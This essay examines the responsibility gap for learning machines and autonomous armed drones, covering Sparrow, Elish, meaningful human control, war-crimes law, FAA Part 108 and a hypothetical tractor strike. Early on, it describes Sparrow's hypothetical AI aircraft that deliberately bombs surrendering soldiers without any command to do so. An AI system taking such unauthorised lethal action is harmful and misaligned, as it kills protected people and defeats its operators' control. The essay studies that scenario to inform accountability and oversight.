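Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns from experience which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator gave no such command, and the programmer's method was sound. Society can accept the loss of a rover, but it is harder to accept the harm in another of his examples, where a robot dog teaches itself to gallop to save its battery and runs into a child. He considers it unrealistic to give up learning machines. He also doubts that a human checker would help, because people often use such machines where no expert is available. Similarly, no operator can check the actions of a drone whose communications are jammed.

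Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war and added the moral premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considers such accountability the least respect an army owes its enemies, and thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He then imagines an aircraft run by an advanced AI that, without malfunctioning, deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers did not choose the bombing, because they built the aircraft to make its own decisions. The commander ordered the mission but could not predict the massacre, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is unethical.

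He accepts that every war includes accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons whose nature makes it "typically impossible" to hold anyone responsible. He criticises anti-personnel mines for the same reason. He thinks requiring a person to approve each use of lethal force would avoid the problem only temporarily, because the military reasons for building autonomous weapons are also reasons to drop that requirement.

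Neither argument fits today's drones exactly. Sparrow himself thought that missiles which merely pursue a target raise no new ethical questions. An army can freeze a drone's software before testing it, so that it learns nothing more in use, but this removes only part of Matthias's worry. The makers of a neural network cannot tell what it has learned by inspecting it, so a frozen drone may still do something none of its testers expected.

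### Decisions made before the attack

Critics reject the idea that responsibility requires control over the specific outcome. A haulier who sends out a lorry with untested brakes is to blame if it hits a pedestrian, even though he did not choose which one. Similarly, a commander chose to launch the drone over that valley, an operator agreed to supervise it, its maker chose the training images, and a certifier chose the tests. Each knew something about the risk and could have acted differently.

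Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, saying that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. He treats that as a separate point, but his critics think it is the main one. By 2023 he was arguing in The Irish Times that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

The critics' reply works well when someone was careless, but less well when the tests were thorough, the map was up to date and everyone involved accepted a small risk for a good reason. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap, and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. Few people think every fatal road accident must have a culprit. But unlike a driver, an army that sends out an armed drone is trying to kill someone, which is a reason to expect more of it.

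Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Victims' relatives would then know who was responsible, and a general who accepted this role would have a strong motive to ask how well the drones had performed in tests. But a person can accept blame without deserving it, and a court should not convict someone merely because they volunteered to be held responsible.

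Sparrow's position has shifted. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he argues that there is an ethical case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings, although he still finds something wrong with it.

### Blame and the nearest operator

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examined accidents in which public accounts focused on operators who had only limited control. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open, but a control-room light showed only that it had been sent the signal to close. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The crew, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft.

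A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, but in doing so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She chose her cases to illustrate the pattern, so they do not show how common it is. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues found support for her argument in surveys, where people blamed the driver more than the automated system when the two shared control of a car and both made mistakes.

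In the best-known case involving a supervisor with a veto, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not brake in time. Uber had earlier cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The remaining operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down for most of those seconds. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault, since an attentive person might have stopped the car. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for having no adequate way to deal with operator complacency, a predictable problem in that job.

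A veto that the supervisor can't use in practice makes such an outcome more likely, because it gives them a duty to stop mistakes without the means to do so. Suppose a supervisor has eight drones and six seconds to react. If one of them attacks a farmhouse, the log will record that the supervisor did not object, which looks like consent. The army also has an incentive to keep the stop button, because it costs less than better software and shifts blame to lower ranks. The British inquiry into the Patriot that shot down a Tornado avoided this problem by examining the crew's training, equipment and target criteria as well as their decision to fire.

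A fair rule would blame supervisors for failing to intervene only if trained people in the same position could usually have done so. Otherwise, whoever set the number of drones or the length of the intervention window should answer for the failure. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a similar approach to self-driving cars. Once the relevant parts are in force, the person in the driving seat will be immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and an authorised company will answer for it instead.

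### Two conditions for meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, according to Liu and Xu. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a philosophical basis by adapting John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility. Under that theory, you are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that you have made your own.

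Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to people and machines working together. Their "tracking" condition requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Their "tracing" condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who understood what it could do and knew that others might rightly hold them responsible. Neither condition requires anyone to approve or watch an action.

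| Arrangement | When the system responds to the right reasons | When its actions trace to someone who understood them |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The operator can see the facts that matter, and can refuse | The operator knows what mistakes the software tends to make |
| Veto | The supervisor notices those facts in time to stop the action | The supervisor knows what the machine will do without a veto |
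| Limits set in advance | The limits or the software cover the reason in question | Whoever set the limits knew what the machine might do within them |

Approval can fail both conditions. If the Israeli officers' accounts of Lavender are accurate, a reviewer who checked only that a target was a man could not respond if he was the wrong man. The strike could be traced to the officer who approved it, but that officer understood little about why the name was on the list. The Patriot launch that killed the F/A-18 pilot could also be traced to an officer, who did not realise what his order would do.

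Limits set in advance account for some reasons better than others. A no-fire area makes a drone respond reliably to the need to protect a hospital, and can be traced to the officer who drew it. But the same drone may not respond at all to a tank crew climbing out to surrender on open ground. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether people control a drone with respect to a particular reason, such as protecting the sick or sparing those who surrender, than whether they control it in general.

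People must still agree on which reasons matter under this theory, since a drone that responded perfectly to a murderous commander would be unacceptable. They must also decide how much the responsible person has to understand. A commander should at least be able to predict what the drone will do in the situations it is likely to meet, but need not be able to read its code. Liu and Xu report that meaningful human control is not yet part of international humanitarian law, and that the United States criticises the idea as subjective.

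### State responsibility and criminal guilt

The law separates a state's responsibility from an individual's guilt. Under a rule dating from 1907, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and must pay compensation if they break the laws of war. A drone is a weapon that those people use, so the state is still responsible when software chooses the target. Victims' lawyers do not have to identify a guilty soldier, but they must show that the state broke a rule. A mistaken attack on civilians may not break one if the attackers took all feasible precautions and reasonably believed that the target was military. Lawyers disagree about how broadly that excuse applies.

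A criminal court has to establish a particular person's state of mind. The statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, so prosecutors would have to prove that a commander meant to attack civilians. Some tribunals have also accepted recklessness. A commander who released a drone over a market, knowing that it could not tell shoppers from soldiers, might therefore be guilty of a war crime, while one who relied on a misleading test certificate probably would not be.

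Commanders can also be guilty of crimes their subordinates commit, if the commanders knew or should have known about the crimes and did nothing. This rule is hard to apply to a drone, because a machine cannot commit a crime. It could apply if a junior officer knowingly marked an inhabited village as empty and the commander allowed it.

A commander who delegates a decision to a machine therefore still has to understand the weapon's limits, check that the information is current, choose a lawful way to attack, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is protected. Officers who neglect these duties may face military discipline even if they have not committed a war crime. Michael Carey, writing for the Lieber Institute, complains that official guidance is too vague about who must decide what. NATO's command-and-control specialists asked at which points a human must remain responsible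 and concluded that it "depends on the impact of the decision at a given moment".

### A foreseeable error with no culprit

Suppose drones attack civilians by mistake in 6 of every 10,000 missions, and twenty commanders each order 500 missions. The chance of at least one mistaken attack is more than 99 per cent. But the chance that any given commander orders a mission that leads to one is only about 26 per cent, and for any single mission it is 0.06 per cent. No commander expects to cause a mistaken attack, although anyone who looks at the whole fleet can foresee one.

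The official who approved the fleet did consider it as a whole, but armies have always used weapons that sometimes miss, and approving one is not a crime. If the drones make fewer mistakes than the crews they replace, approving them may even be the right decision. The people they kill by mistake are then victims of a policy that was reasonable on the whole, and no individual is guilty of killing them.

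Accountability can also fail when people make every decision, as they did in an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the crew had followed a car for hours in the belief that it was carrying explosives. An inspector general found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. This weakens Sparrow's argument, because human approval still left no one to hold responsible. But the people involved could at least explain what they had believed and why, which is part of what Sparrow thinks relatives deserve.

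Compensation is also uncertain. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Families sued the United States and companies that made the ship's equipment, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the deaths occurred in combat. Four years later, in a deal with Iran, the US government agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

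In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should pay for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons even if no one was at fault, much as companies do for some dangerous activities. This would compensate victims and give armies a financial reason to reduce errors. However, victims' relatives still would not know whom to blame, and a rich country might simply treat the payments as a cost of war.

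### Pilots and companies in civil aviation

*Part 107* (2016) of the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, covers small civil drones. It requires each flight to have a remote pilot, who is "directly responsible" for the drone and has final authority over it. Before the flight, the pilot must also make sure that the drone will pose no undue hazard if it goes out of control for any reason. Nobody may pilot more than one drone at a time, and FAA guidance quoted in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of Multiple Small Unmanned Aircraft* says this limit applies even when the drones are automated. But the FAA can waive the one-drone rule, which is on the eCFR's *List of regulations subject to waiver* (2016).

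In August 2025 the FAA proposed new rules, known as Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, companies running the higher-risk operations would need an operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who oversee the drones and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) calls this a "corporate responsibility model", because the organisation, rather than an individual, would have primary responsibility for safety. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning that the pilot's role shrinks as drones become more autonomous.

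This change is sensible because a company can fix its software or hire more staff, while a coordinator usually can't. But it does not fully protect the coordinator, because companies would have to record which staff were assigned to each flight, and a coordinator whose job is to intervene "if necessary" is an obvious person to blame when a drone hits someone. The FAA would decide case by case whether a company may fly several drones at once, which would be a good time to check whether the coordinator could really step in.

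Part 108 is not yet law, and the final rule may differ from the proposal. The FAA sent the final version to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026 without making its contents public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still under review on 3 December, four days before a statutory deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

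The European Union already puts the main duties on the operator, which can be a company. For medium-risk flights, the operator must name a remote pilot or, if the drone flies autonomously, assign the pilot's tasks to someone. A new EU product liability directive also treats software as a product, so people injured by a defective drone can claim against its maker without proving negligence. The directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

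### One strike and its records

Good records can show which decision went wrong. Carey wants every boundary on a commander's map to have a named author, a rating, a time and an expiry, so that investigators have specific details to check.

In a hypothetical case, a drone destroys a tractor at 14:31, killing a farmer and his two sons. The map showed the area as empty, and drones were allowed to attack armoured vehicles there autonomously until 14:40. A sergeant supervising eight drones had a stop button, and the first news reports say that she failed to press it.

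| Record | What investigators find | The failure | Who may have to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map entry | A major marked the area as empty at 09:10 | The entry was wrong by 14:31 | The major, depending on the evidence |
| Evidence for it | A photograph from the day before. At 11:30 a patrol told another office that farmers had returned | The report never reached the major | Headquarters staff |
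| Expiry | The major renewed the permission at 14:00, four seconds after opening the form | He did not check for new reports | The major |
| System rating | 96 per cent accuracy on armoured vehicles, in clear weather and with no tractors in the test | The test left out a likely mistake | The certifier |
| Sensor log | Blowing dust, and a tractor labelled as an armoured vehicle with 91 per cent confidence | The drone was operating outside its test conditions | The commander who sent it, and the maker if it hid a known fault |
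| Override attempts | The picture reached the sergeant six seconds before the drone fired. She pressed stop after eight | She had too little time | Whoever gave her eight drones and a six-second window |

The sergeant did press the button, and few people would have been faster. If the picture had been on her screen for forty seconds and had clearly shown a tractor, she would have had a case to answer. If the drone had fired at 14:43, it would have broken its own time limit, and the investigators would have looked into the people who built and checked it.

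The major's renewal is the clearest fault, because a call to the other office would probably have uncovered the patrol's report. He believed the area was empty, so a war crimes charge would almost certainly fail, but the army could discipline him for neglect. Headquarters should answer for keeping the report where he would not see it. Each person involved can rightly say that someone else could have prevented the deaths, but that is no reason to excuse them all.

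If the photograph had been an hour old, no patrol had reported anything, and the tests had included tractors and dust, the same records would show that everyone involved had been careful and a family had still been killed. Investigators could not use the records to identify a culprit in that case, only to show the relatives that they had looked for one.

The records also have to survive. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its own log, and jamming may stop it sending a copy first. The map entry, its evidence and the rating are safer because they exist before launch. Someone outside the unit should hold them so that nobody can alter them afterwards. The records must also cover messages between offices, since the drone's log alone would never have led anyone to the patrol's report in the tractor case. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic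 AI*, describe a similar chain of records for AI agents, from the source data to the effect of an action, with an entry for each handoff.

### What would settle the dispute

Sparrow's claim that it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible is partly about frequency, so investigators could test it. Two independent teams could examine the same 200 mistaken attacks, some real and some staged, half with human approval and half without, and identify any decisions at fault. If both teams found no fault in 40 of the autonomous attacks but only 5 of the approved ones, that would strongly support his claim. If the numbers were about the same, autonomy would not be the main cause of the gap in responsibility. People could still disagree about the moral question of whether answering for a reasonable risk is enough when that risk kills someone.

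A simpler experiment would test whether a useless veto attracts blame. Researchers could give military investigators two versions of the tractor case, identical except that in one the sergeant has a stop button and six seconds to use it. If the investigators blamed her more in that version, armies should stop counting such buttons as a form of accountability.

Before a unit flies autonomous missions, the people who set its limits, certified its drones and decided how many drones each supervisor oversees could each sign for their own decision. The unit would not be ready if they failed a prediction test like the one suggested earlier for readbacks, or if nobody was willing to sign.

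A judge may eventually have to decide whether using a drone outside its certified conditions is reckless enough to be a crime. States negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons could agree to publish their investigations and to compensate victims without proof of fault. For civil drones, the FAA's enforcement records will show whether Part 108 has moved responsibility to companies in practice. It will not have done so if regulators mostly penalise flight coordinators for failures that better software or more staff would have prevented.
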